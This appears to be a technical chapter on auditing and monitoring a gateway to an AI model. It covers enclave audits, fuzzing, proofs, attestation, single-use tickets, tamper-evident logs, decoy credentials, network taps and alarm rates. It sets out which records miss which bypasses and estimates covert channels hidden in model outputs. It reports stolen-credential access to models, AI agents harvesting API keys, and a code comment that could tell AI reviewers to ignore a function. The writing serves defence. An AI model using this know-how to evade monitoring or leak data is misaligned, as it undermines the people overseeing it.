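The claim "The test questions are safe" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the attacker or what counts as a leak. A testable version would be "In gateway version 12, customers with valid credentials learn nothing about any test question beyond the rounded totals, even if they cooperate with each other." Two runs with the same rounded total but different replies would refute it.

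The Nitro System is the hardware and software underlying Amazon's rented cloud machines. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori lists seven claims about the system that the security company NCC Group examined for Amazon. One is that the system always logs access to its administrative calls, so a single unlogged use would refute this claim.

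When an auditor finds that a claim holds only under a condition, the audit report has to state that condition beside the claim. For example, Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages with a language model that runs inside enclaves. Meta wants no attacker to be able to single out one user without trying to break into the whole service. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that this holds only if Meta does not collude with an outside company such as Fastly, which relays the requests, or Cloudflare, which keeps the transparency log.

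### Listing what reaches the system

To make the list, the auditor scans the network from outside and inside, reads the routing rules in force on the servers, and looks for accounts, scheduled jobs and debugging tools. For the example gateway, the comparison with the specification might look like this:

| Item | On the running system | In the specification | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five calls | Yes | Yes | Audit each one |
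| A status page showing how many requests are waiting | Yes | No | Remove it, because it reveals other customers' activity |
| A direct connection from a partner's server to the model | Yes | No | Close it, because it is a bypass |
| A route for HALT orders that avoids the host | No | Yes | Build it, because an intruder on the host can block HALT |

The list also needs to include every input that isn't a call. An enclave receives settings, disks and descriptions of its hardware from the host, and a hostile host can tamper with them. Hess, Hussain and colleagues at the security company Trail of Bits examined Private Processing separately from NCC Group. In *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (2025), they found that a host could compromise Meta's enclaves through environment variables, the settings that an operating system gives a program when it starts. A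 host could also insert hardware description tables, which can contain code that the enclave's operating system runs. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that a host could attach extra network connections to an enclave, through which private data could have left.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability". Meta fixed all three flaws the audit found. A list of the service's documented calls would have included none of the inputs involved.

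When a system can contact many services, auditors have to look less closely at each one. Google's Private AI Compute runs AI requests from phones on Google's servers. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 370 services that the system's programs could contact. They could check each service only lightly, and some links to the services' definitions returned nothing. The example gateway sends data only to the core, the log store and its customers, so an auditor can fully trace every outgoing connection.

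### Four ways to examine the code

| Method | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code review: a person or an AI model reads the code | Missing checks, excessive privileges, and code that serves no purpose in the specification | Mistakes that look correct, and effects spread over many files |
| Fuzzing: a program sends huge numbers of generated inputs | Crashes, memory errors and badly handled formats | Faults that need one rare value, and leaks that cause no visible error |
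| Symbolic execution: a tool works out which inputs lead down each path through the code | Rare values and odd combinations of fields | Faults that appear only in long loops or large programs |
| Proof: a computer checks a mathematical argument that covers every input | Any violation of the stated property in the code covered | Properties that nobody stated, and faults in the compiler or hardware |

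#### Code review

Suppose the first draft of the code for HALT checks each signature on an order and accepts the order unless a signature is invalid. A reviewer asks what happens to an order with no signatures. The code finds no invalid signature, so it accepts the order and stops the model.

Anderson and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in a library that Google uses for attested connections. One function checks that each successful attestation belongs to the current session, but it also reports success if no attestation succeeded. They recorded this as an observation instead of a security finding because other code should prevent that case, but they advised Google to make the function fail when it occurs.

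#### Fuzzing

A fuzzer needs some sign that an input has caused a fault. A crash is easy to detect, but EVALUATE can leak a test result in a normal reply. To detect such leaks, the auditor can run two copies of the gateway, with generated answers in place of the model's and a simulated clock in place of the 20-minute wait. The two sets of answers differ but have the same total. The fuzzer sends the same requests to both copies and reports any difference between the replies. Once the fuzzer generated a case with no answer to the first question, this test would catch the earlier fault in which EVALUATE returned UNAVAILABLE for such cases.

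Faults triggered only by rare values are harder for a fuzzer to find. If a single value of a 32-bit field triggers the fault, a fuzzer that tries 10,000 random values a second needs about five days on average to find it. For a 64-bit field, it would need about 58 million years. Many fuzzers keep inputs that reach new code and vary them. This helps when a program checks a value piece by piece, but not when it compares the whole value at once.

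Hess and colleagues fuzzed the interfaces between Meta's hosts and enclaves. They also ran the enclaves under altered virtualisation software, which let them act as a hostile host.

#### Symbolic execution

The second draft of the HALT code counts the valid signatures and requires two. This looks correct, and fuzzing would probably reveal little, because almost any random change to a signature makes it invalid.

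A symbolic execution tool runs the code with symbols in place of actual values and collects the conditions for each path. The auditor replaces the signature check with a simple model that can answer "valid" or "invalid", then asks whether any order meets these conditions:

accepted(*order*) and holder(*signature*<sub>1</sub>) = holder(*signature*<sub>2</sub>)

The tool returns an order that carries the same person's signature twice. With this fault, anyone who has one of the five keys can stop the service. In the earlier calculation, that raises a thief's chance of being able to stop it within a year from 0.38% to 9.6%.

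Pandora, the tool that found 200 new vulnerable places at enclave boundaries, uses symbolic execution. This method is limited by the number of paths. Twenty independent yes-or-no decisions create 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, paths, and a loop can create an unlimited number. Auditors usually cap how many times a tool follows each loop, so it misses faults that need more repetitions.

#### Proof

The third draft counts different key holders. A proof can establish the following for every possible order, however many signatures it carries:

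accepted(*order*) ⟹ at least two different holders validly signed *order*

The theorem can still be too weak. If the gateway issues a holder a new key but keeps the old one on its list, and records the two keys as belonging to different holders, one person can stop the model without violating the theorem.

Amazon has applied proof to a much larger program. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a small component of the Nitro System that controls all access to the memory of customers' virtual machines. Amazon's engineers proved that the engine keeps each machine's data private and unaltered, that the verified calls follow their specification, and that the code has no runtime or memory errors. AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine* says the team wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust to make these proofs easier.

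Wilson (2026) reports in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* that the proofs run to 330,000 lines. A computer checks each step, so an auditor doesn't have to read them all, but does have to read the theorems, the assumptions and the list of calls covered. Saidi states that the proofs cover the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assume that the compiler and hardware are correct. As with seL4, conventional tests are still useful for everything outside those limits.

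### From source code to the running program

Anything the auditor learns from the source code applies to the service only if the service runs that code. Four links connect the two:

| Link | What the auditor would see if the operator ran different code | How the link can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build, from source to image | The image the auditor builds differs from the operator's image | The build inserts the date or fetches a newer library, so honest builds differ too |
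| Measurement, from image to hash | A hash that belongs to no audited image | The host changes the program's behaviour through an input that the measurement leaves out |
| Transparency log, from hash to public record | A new entry that nobody has audited, or no entry, in which case callers' software should refuse to connect | Nobody reads the log, old entries stay valid, or the log's keeper shows people different records |
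| Attestation, from hash to live session | A signed measurement that is not on the approved list | The caller accepts an old statement, or the attacker has a stolen signing key |

A reproducible build gives the same image, bit for bit, whenever anyone repeats it from the same source. The developer has to pin the version of the compiler and every library, and remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps. Otherwise the auditor cannot tell whether a mismatch comes from a hidden change or just a different timestamp.

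Hess and colleagues found weaknesses in several of these links at Meta. Nobody outside the company could rebuild the images from public source code. Three flaws in the log would have stopped researchers from listing every image that handled users' messages. WhatsApp's software did not check that an attestation was fresh or effectively require up-to-date processor firmware. Bakos Lang and colleagues reported that an attacker could have kept using an old image with known flaws indefinitely. Meta fixed these problems before launch, except the lack of reproducible builds.

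To run malicious code today, Meta would have to put the malicious image's hash in the public log or find a flaw in the checks. Meta plans to release the images, so researchers could examine the malicious one, but they would have to work out its behaviour from machine code and could not start until Meta released it. Hess and colleagues therefore recommend that Meta commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it.

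Google's chain depended more on Google. In the design that Anderson and colleagues reviewed, a phone trusts a public key. Google's key service uses the matching private key only for servers that another internal system, Borg Prime, has approved after checking their attestations. If Google as an organisation decided to approve a server that copied users' data, the phone would not detect this. Google published hashes of the server programs, but only Google and auditors it admitted to its internal systems could verify the components. It was also unclear whether the log covered every configuration file that affects security. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

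Even an unbroken attestation chain only identifies the code. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) writes that attestation lets the parties confirm that a program keeps confidential data safe, but this is true only if somebody has read the measured program and judged it correctly.

### What the published reviews covered

The statement of what nobody examined shows how far an audit's conclusions reach. Four published reviews of three systems differ greatly in this respect:

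| Review | Effort | Scope | Findings | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, by Hess and colleagues | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 days on fixes | Design, infrastructure and code, with fuzzing | 28, of which 8 high severity | 16 resolved, 4 partly, 8 unresolved |
| Meta, by Bakos Lang and colleagues | 115 person-days | Seven claims, tested mainly by reading code | 21 | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 risks accepted |
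| Google, by Anderson and colleagues | 100 person-days | Architecture and selected components | 11, none above medium risk | All listed only as "reported" |
| AWS Nitro, by NCC Group | Architecture review in late 2022 | Seven claims about the design | No gaps that would undermine the claims | None needed |

The counts do not show which systems are more secure, because 12 of the 28 findings by Hess and colleagues are informational, and companies differ in how readily they record such points. A design review also cannot find most mistakes in code. Meta's design called for isolated enclaves, but the environment-variable flaw was in the implementation.

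The Nitro review was the narrowest. Redford's *Public Report* (2023) describes it as an architecture review focused on specific claims. According to NCC Group's *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (2023), it relied mostly on interviews and Amazon's design documents, and excluded the virtualisation software, firmware, special-purpose cards and physical security. Liguori quotes its conclusion that there were no gaps "as a matter of design". The review therefore supports the claim that Amazon designed no way for employees to log in, but provides little evidence about whether a programming error created one.

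Anderson and colleagues excluded the phone apps from their review of Google's system, along with the AMD platform that isolates some of the enclaves. Google says an external auditor validated its system design and calls this a foundation for deeper verification later. That is fair for the design, but the review did not cover the isolation the design depends on. In their review for Meta, Hess and colleagues did not examine physical attacks, the outside companies' software, or AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware.

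Trail of Bits writes that Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, but the full report lists two high-severity findings as only partly resolved. Another eight are unresolved, three of low severity and five informational. Google said it was working on its reviewers' findings and had already corrected some smaller problems. NCC Group listed all 11 findings as "reported", so Google's statement is the only evidence readers have of any repairs.

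#### Apple's public inspection

Apple relies more on letting outsiders inspect its systems. Its Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for Apple's devices. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish every program image, provide research tools, and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode through its bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws.

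Researchers can then choose their own questions and return after each release, whereas a hired team leaves when its contract ends. But no researcher is required to look, and those who find nothing seldom publish. If no one reports a flaw, the public therefore cannot tell whether a hundred people checked the relevant code or none did. A program image is also much harder to understand than source code.

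A hired audit and public checks work better together. The hired team can read private source code and report how many days it spent, and the public can check that later images match the log. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta provide tools that let researchers run its images on ordinary cloud services and compare the resulting measurements with the log.

### Estimating what an auditor misses

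An audit may find nothing because the code is sound or because the auditor missed the faults. To tell which, one can plant known faults in a copy of the code and count how many the auditor finds. In the AEGIS pilot, one AI agent found all ten planted faults and another found eight.

Suppose a reviewer finds each fault of this kind with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is *p*<sup>10</sup>. A 95% interval leaves out values of *p* so low that a result this good would occur less than 2.5% of the time, so its lower end solves:

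*p*<sup>10</sup> = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.69

For eight of ten, the lower end is the value of *p* at which the chance of finding eight or more is 2.5%. The upper end is the value at which the chance of finding eight or fewer is 2.5%.

| Planted faults found | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 36 of 36 | 90% to 100% |
| 72 of 72 | 95% to 100% |

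The pilot does not show that one agent is better than the other. They disagreed about two faults, and if they were equally good, there would be a 50% chance that both disagreements favoured the same agent. The pilot also provides little evidence about false alarms. Neither agent reported a fault in the clean version, but that result from a single version is consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0% to 97.5%.

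The width of the interval matters when an auditor moves on to real code. If a gateway contains five real faults and the auditor has an 80% chance of finding each one, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. That chance is 98% at the low end of the interval for eight of ten and 14% at the high end.

Even these figures may be too favourable. A person who plants a fault usually changes a line that worked, and the altered line may stand out from the code around it. Real faults are often omissions, such as the missing rule against test sets that share questions. A reviewer who expects planted faults may also search harder than usual. The team can make the test more realistic by reintroducing faults that engineers have fixed, having someone other than the auditor choose them, and keeping the number secret.

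Two independent reviews of the same code allow another estimate. If team A finds 12 faults, team B finds 10, and 6 are the same, then B found half of A's faults. B's 10 are therefore perhaps half of all the faults:

total ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The teams have found 16 different faults, so about four remain. This estimate tends to be too low because both teams find the obvious faults, so their findings overlap more than they would by chance. The two reviews at Meta overlapped, and both teams reported, for example, old transparency log entries that never expired and weaknesses in how phones received the keys for the anonymous relay.

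### Who should audit

The developer's engineers should check the system first, since they know it best and can fix faults easily. They also share the assumptions of the people who built it, so an outside team should repeat the check. Whoever relies on the claim, such as a large customer or a regulator, should help decide what the audit covers.

The audited company commissioned all four published reviews. They still have value, since Hess and colleagues published eight high-severity findings about a client. But a company that hires its auditor can influence the result through the scope, the access it grants, the time it pays for and the terms of publication.

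Limited access was the clearest problem at Google. To check that crashes did not save users' data, Anderson and colleagues had to watch a shared screen while Google's staff crashed the programs. They relied on Google's own tools and could not confirm Google's statement that only three programs handled raw user data. They reported these limits. An auditor could rely less on Google by choosing a server at random and causing the crash without its help.

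Auditors also have limited time. At Google, the public summary took 15 of the 100 person-days, leaving 85 to examine the system. NCC Group carried out three of the four reviews, so any kind of fault its methods tend to miss could go unnoticed at all three companies. To reduce this risk, a developer can change auditors every few years. The contract should let the auditor publish the scope, effort and unresolved findings without the developer's approval, with only a short delay allowed for urgent repairs.

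#### What AI reviewers add

An AI agent can read a short gateway's code after every change, and this costs little enough to make daily review practical. It can also write fuzzing programs and attempt proofs. A proof checker then confirms or rejects each proof, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the agent.

Running several agents helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, only 4% of faults get past both, but if they miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. An auditor should therefore use models from different developers as well as human reviewers. A developer that checks its gateway using only its own model has no independent audit.

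The agents need the specification as well as the code. In an experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, a model working from code alone wrote tests that enforced existing faults. An attacker who contributes code could write a comment telling the agents to ignore a function, so at least one agent should read a copy without comments.

### When to audit again

An audit covers the version the auditor examined. Bakos Lang and colleagues warned that Meta was still changing its code and that the launched version might differ from the one they had read. The audit report should therefore state the measurement of the audited program, so that callers can use an attestation to check whether the running version is the one in the report.

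A full audit after every spelling correction would be wasteful. The developer should decide in advance which changes require a new outside audit and which parts of the audit to repeat:

| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New field | CLASSIFY returns a confidence figure | The count of bits disclosed, the comparison of two runs, and the search for harmful combinations with other calls |
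| New class of caller | A reseller sends requests for its own customers | Permission tests for all five calls, and the limits that assume one account per customer |
| New dependency | A library reads uploaded documents | A review of the library, the reproducible build, and a check of outgoing connections |
| New privilege | The gateway may read the weight file to report its version | Every claim about what an intruder in the gateway can reach |

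The last change would let an intruder in the gateway copy the weights, even though the code that reads the version might be only three lines long. A change's size is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs an audit.

According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, several people review every change, and significant changes also get a security review from Amazon's independent security team and the engineers of its cloud computing service. These reviews are internal, and somebody at Amazon has to decide which changes are significant. A published list of the changes that trigger a security review would leave less room for judgement.

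Audits can also become outdated as a system changes. Wilson's 2026 presentation still lists NCC Group's 2023 review as independent validation of the Nitro System, alongside the new Isolation Engine. That review cannot support any claim about the engine, which Amazon first announced in 2025. Saidi writes that Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs.

Apple's service has changed even more. It first ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres, and Apple is now extending it to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple keeps an append-only record of the new hardware and, for parts that could leak users' data, bases attestation on at least two independent suppliers. It also said that the full set of protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview, so an audit at the start would have described a weaker system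 than the one Apple intended to finish with.

Developers cannot wait for an outside audit before making urgent repairs. Hess and colleagues suggest that if Meta has to delay publishing an image, for instance to keep an unfixed flaw secret, it should hire an independent reviewer to examine the change and publish the result. The developer of the example gateway could install an urgent fix at once, mark that version as unaudited in the transparency log, and give the outside reviewer a deadline of a few days.

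## Detecting calls that go round the interface

After an audit, an engineer may connect a partner directly to the model, or a thief may buy a customer's credential, so the developer also has to monitor the running system. Each of the four events below appears in some records but not others.

| Event | Example | Record that would show it | Record that would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlisted route to the core | A partner's overnight jobs go straight to the model | The meter on the accelerators, and records of network connections | The gateway's log, which covers only requests that reached the gateway |
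| Misuse of the management interface | Somebody with an operator's account lets a customer use EVALUATE on a rival's test set | The log of configuration changes, compared with the changes that managers approved | The gateway's log, where the customer's later requests look permitted |
| A valid credential in the wrong hands | A thief sends requests as the publishing firm | Sign-in records of networks and devices, and the firm's own list of its requests | The meter, because every job has a gateway record |
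| A replaced gateway | An intruder installs a version that approves everything | Attestations that outsiders request and check | The gateway's log, because the replacement writes it |

A request made with a stolen but valid credential passes every check that the specification requires, so strictly speaking it does not bypass the gateway. The developer still needs to detect the theft, but has to use different evidence.

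### Matching jobs to gateway records

Accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model, do the same work whether or not a request came through the gateway. The developer can therefore meter this work and compare it with the gateway's log, a procedure called reconciliation. Any job without a matching record in the log came by another route.

The simplest version compares daily totals. Suppose the gateway logs 800 million output tokens in a day and the accelerators meter 803 million. Some difference is normal, because jobs crash halfway or run past midnight. If past gaps varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4 million, the excess is:

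(803 − 800) / 0.4 = 7.5 standard deviations

Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, even though it is less than 0.4% of the day's tokens. But an intruder who used 0.8 million tokens a day, enough for 1,600 replies of 500 tokens each, would add only two standard deviations to the gap. An alarm set at two standard deviations would also sound on about eight days a year when there was no intruder.

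Adding up the gaps over several days makes an intruder easier to detect. After 14 days the intruder's excess is 11.2 million tokens, while the standard deviation of the total gap has grown only to 0.4 × √14, or about 1.5 million, so the excess is about 7.5 standard deviations. This works only if the daily gaps are independent and average zero when there is no intruder. A meter that reads 0.1% too high would produce the same excess of 0.8 million tokens every day, and staff who had learned to ignore that error would miss the intruder.

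Reconciliation can also reveal gaps in the specification. The specified log record for EVALUATE contains no token count, yet a run of 1,000 questions at up to 200 tokens each can use 200,000 tokens. Without that count, four such runs would look exactly like the intruder's calls. The developer should add a token count to the log, but not to the caller's reply.

Fine-tuning and copying the weight file produce no output tokens, so the meter should also record every job and every read of the weights. It should run outside the software it measures, because an intruder who controls the model server could otherwise lower the meter's count. A meter on the developer's machines cannot detect someone running stolen weights elsewhere.

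### Single-use tickets

The developer can replace this estimate with a check on each job. The part of the gateway that decides permissions issues a signed ticket for every request it accepts, and the core refuses any job without one. In the example gateway it would work like this:

1. The permission check approves a request and signs a ticket containing a serial number, the name of the call, a hash of the request, a token limit and an expiry time one minute away.
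2. The loader, the trusted program that runs the model, checks the signature and the expiry time. It also checks that the hash matches the request and that nobody has used the serial number before.
3. The loader marks the number as used before it starts the model. If it waited until the end, two copies of a ticket could run at once.
4. The loader stops the job at the token limit.
5. Afterwards, a separate program confirms that every used serial number appears in the gateway's log.

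The partner's overnight jobs would now fail on the first night. The refusals would also be a reliable alarm, because a working gateway never sends a job without a ticket. An intruder might hide 0.8 million tokens a day in the totals, but could not run even one job without a ticket.

The loader only has to store used numbers for a short time. At a million calls a day, with each ticket valid for one minute, about 700 tickets are valid at any moment. If there are several loaders, each ticket can name one of them, so that nobody can use the same ticket on two machines. A loader that restarts and loses its list of used numbers should refuse all tickets issued before the restart.

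Staff jobs need tickets as well. If the core accepted unticketed jobs from the engineering team, an intruder would look for a way to use that exception. The management interface can issue separate tickets for fine-tuning and tests.

An intruder who steals the signing key can forge tickets, but step 5 will expose them because the gateway never logged their serial numbers. Taking over the permission check is more serious because it lets the intruder produce genuine tickets with matching records. An intruder with stolen credentials can also get genuine tickets.

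### Tamper-evident logs

An intruder who can edit the gateway's log can add a record for each forged ticket or delete the evidence of a configuration change. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each entry's hash covers the record and the previous hash:

hash<sub>n</sub> = H(hash<sub>n−1</sub>, record<sub>n</sub>)

Changing one old record changes every hash after it. An intruder on the log server could recalculate them all, so the developer regularly sends the latest hash to an outside auditor or transparency log. If the developer does this every ten minutes, the intruder can rewrite undetected only the records added since the last hash was sent, which is at most about 7,000 calls if the system handles a million a day.

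The chain shows that nobody changed the records later, but not that they were true or complete when the gateway wrote them. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes criminals who used companies' stolen Amazon credentials to access language models. The companies could not see what the criminals had done because none had turned on full logging, and the default logs left out prompts and outputs.

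Keeping every prompt creates a new store of customers' secrets and may break a promise to keep no copies. The developer can store a hash of each text instead. Investigators can then confirm whether a text they have found passed through the gateway, though they cannot search for texts they don't have. Readers of the log could identify short texts by hashing guesses, so the developer should hash each text together with a random value that those readers cannot see.

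### Valid credentials in the wrong hands

To find a stolen credential, the developer has to look for differences between the thief's requests and the customer's. The publishing firm's software sends contracts overnight from one office network, so a request at noon from another country would stand out. The firm can also compare its own records with the gateway's. If it sent 12,000 requests last month and the gateway recorded 14,500, somebody else probably sent the other 2,500.

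Alarms based on volume miss the first stage of a theft. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on cases investigated by Google's threat researchers and its incident-response company, Mandiant. One group of thieves collected API keys from public code and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. At a later stage, a supplier of stolen keys to a resale service made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, about 17 a second, and left one victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

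Those cases confirm that criminals use stolen credentials to reach AI models, but the researchers do not describe any of the models as restricted. The best-known report of outsiders reaching a restricted model in 2026 is only partly confirmed. In April, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model for finding software flaws that hackers could also exploit. Bloomberg then reported that unauthorised users had gained access to it. According to Fortune's summary of that report (2026), one of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. They were still using the model when Bloomberg published.

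According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and said it had detected no breach beyond that environment. VKTR, a technology news site, wrote soon afterwards that the company had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had revoked the access. The basic claim therefore still depends on Bloomberg's source.

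If the account is accurate, the group did not use the model for cyberattacks, so a filter looking for them would probably have missed it. A record of the devices that used the contractor's credential would have been more likely to reveal the group. The Next Web attributes the incident to a gap between Anthropic's controls and those of a vendor with credentials. A developer can narrow such a gap by tying each credential to a key held in one device, so that a copied credential fails on any other. The developer also should not rely on a secret address, since outsiders can guess an address that follows a pattern.

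Outside software linked to a company's sign-in system can expose accounts too. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers at the security company Hacktron reached some OpenAI users' ChatGPT and Codex accounts in July 2026. They used a flaw in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's community forum, where people can sign in with their OpenAI accounts. The researchers were looking for flaws to report, but a criminal with the same access would have looked to OpenAI like the account holders.

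### Decoy credentials

The developer can create a decoy credential for an invented customer, put it in the gateway's credential store and raise an alarm the first time it is used. No real customer has this credential, so anyone who uses it must have found it somewhere they should not have looked. If the developer puts a different decoy in each backup, code repository and partner's system, the decoy that is used also shows which of them leaked.

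Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos planted unique links and credentials as decoys in about two million prompts and sent the prompts through AI providers. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the decoys exposed breaches at three providers, none of which had noticed. The earliest breach began in mid-July.

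The largest breach involved about 200 planted keys for Amazon's cloud. The researchers had sent each key in a single request to one provider. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thief must have been copying traffic where it first arrived. Records of the model's work would not have included those requests.

A decoy can be used without a criminal break-in. Crawlers run by AI companies followed some of the planted links, and some marketplace sellers had turned on logging and read the prompts. A login attempt with a planted key is stronger evidence of theft than a visit to a planted link. Thieves tested some keys within hours, but one link took 24 days to appear in a Chinese workplace chat. Decoys do not detect a thief who copies only real credentials or never uses what was stolen.

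Decoys can also be whole servers. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes Amazon's network of imitation services, some of which look like AI gateways. In November the network received requests from AI agents that were searching for API keys in exposed applications, including LiteLLM. The requests contained the agents' working notes, which named hundreds of targets. Amazon warned that the agents had not necessarily broken into all of them.

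For the example gateway, a decoy that always returns an ordinary error is safer than one that works, and it still raises the alarm. When the security company Permiso published a working Amazon key on GitHub in 2024, a thief began using it within minutes. The key handled more than 75,000 requests in two days, Krebs on Security reports. Permiso learned what the thief wanted, but the thief got two days' free use of a model.

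### Looking in from outside

The developer's inventory won't include a server that somebody set up and forgot. An outside scan may find it by trying every address the developer owns and every name listed for the developer in the public logs of web certificates, which browsers use to identify sites. The scanner then asks each server for an answer without presenting a credential.

In 2026 the security company Intruder used these certificate logs to find about two million hosts with a million exposed services, and described the results in a contributed article in The Hacker News. The team sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers that used Ollama, a program for running language models, and listed a connected model. About 1,600 of them (31%) answered without asking for a login. Across all the servers, 518 of the models were connections to well-known commercial models from companies such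 as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The team also found more than 90 exposed installations of tools for building AI agents.

Intruder sells such scans, and its article ends by advertising them. The company claims that AI systems were more exposed than any other software it had investigated, but gives no comparison figures. The count of servers that answered is easier to accept, because anyone could repeat the test. However, the count is not an estimate of how many company gateways are open, since the sample covered only hosts that a certificate search could find, and some of the servers may have been hobby projects.

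The 518 connections are a particular problem for model providers. If a customer puts such a server on the internet without a login, strangers can send prompts through it under the customer's credential. The provider's scan will not find the server, because the server runs on the customer's machine, and the provider's log will record every request as the customer's.

A scan also cannot show whether the program at a familiar address is still the right one. Calling ATTEST can, but a single check at start-up proves little about the following month, so a monitor outside the developer's network should call it with fresh numbers at unpredictable times. If the monitor checks every ten minutes on average, a replacement that stays in place for half an hour has about a 5% chance (e<sup>−3</sup>) of avoiding every check.

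An intruder who controls the network could connect the monitor to the real gateway and customers to a false one. Customers' software therefore also needs to check the attestation of its own session, as AEGIS does. Repeated attestation also does not detect an intruder who takes over the genuine program after it starts, because the measurement stays the same.

### Recording the traffic on every cable

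All the methods so far depend on records that the developer controls, but a regulator or a rival state may suspect that the developer itself is running undeclared jobs. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed the network taps described earlier for that situation.

The taps include passive optical splitters, which send part of the light in a fibre down a second one. A splitter runs no software that an intruder could change. Another splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the outside verifier receives, so the developer can confirm that the copy contains only hashes and no customer text.

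The developer stores the readable traffic, including the prompts, so the checking facility can repeat the work behind any hash the verifier picks. Replies sent by an unlisted route would also have hashes, which the developer would have to explain. But calls made with a stolen credential would look normal in this record.

Hashes of very short messages would reveal their contents. If each message held one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 messages together.

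#### The Secure Gateway Device

The Secure Gateway Device sits between the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic and the network that leads to the accelerators. It erases hidden signals in message headers and timing.

Some header fields have to be random, because predictable values would let attackers hijack connections. But if either side chose the values, it could hide a message in them. The developer and the verifier therefore each commit to a number and then reveal it, and they combine the two numbers with exclusive or (XOR). As long as one number is random, the other side cannot choose the result. The device also briefly holds messages to release them on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information in their timing.

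In theory, the storage is affordable. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators producing 200 million tokens a second would need about 1,260 petabytes to store a year's traffic. The team estimates that the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They deliberately estimated high by assuming that every token travels in its own 200-byte message.

#### What remains untested

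Nobody has yet tested the whole device in practice. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built devices that clean headers at that speed, so the shortfall is probably not fundamental. The team wants specialists in network and physical security to attack the design before anyone relies on it.

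The largest known weakness is in the replies themselves. Even if a verifier reruns the model, rounding leaves a dishonest operator about 0.1 bits per token to hide data in. For 200,000 accelerators producing 2,000 tokens a second each, this amounts to:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, 1 TB would leave in under three days. This is the worst case, in which every accelerator is fully busy and the operator controls every reply. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would reduce the channel's capacity, and some developers have begun to do so. Faking hardware failures to send a signal would transmit only about 1,000 bits a day at normal failure rates.

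Radio signals, power lines and heat could carry information out even with a tap on every cable, so guards and sensors have to cover those channels.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose the gateway handles a million calls a day, five of which are bypasses. A detector catches 80% of bypasses and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest calls. Both rates sound good, but the detector raises about 1,004 alarms:

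- 5 × 80% = 4 real alarms
- 999,995 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only 0.4% of the alarms are real. If staff spend ten minutes on each one, they need 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff will soon start closing alarms without reading them.

Catching more bypasses barely helps. Even a perfect detection rate would give only five real alarms in 1,005. Reducing the false alarms matters far more:

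| Detector | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, 0.1% false alarms | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| One signal, 0.01% false alarms | 4 | 100 | 3.8% |
| Two independent signals, each with 0.1% false alarms | 3.2 | 1 | 76% |

The last row requires both signals to occur on the same call, so the detector misses slightly more bypasses. It also requires the signals to be independent. An unfamiliar network and an unusual hour are not independent, because both occur when a customer's employee travels. A missing ticket or a used decoy makes a better alarm, since honest callers hardly ever produce either.

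In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft about treaties between rival states, Cankaya examines what to do about an alarm nobody can explain. A hash may fail to match because somebody cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software has a fault. The agreement will collapse if the parties treat every mismatch as cheating, but detection won't deter a cheat who can always blame a malfunction. Cankaya proposes first testing the system to learn its usual false alarms, then agreeing in advance on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. Such a plan would also help a developer and its partners, because a partner accused of misusing a credential may otherwise refuse to open its logs.

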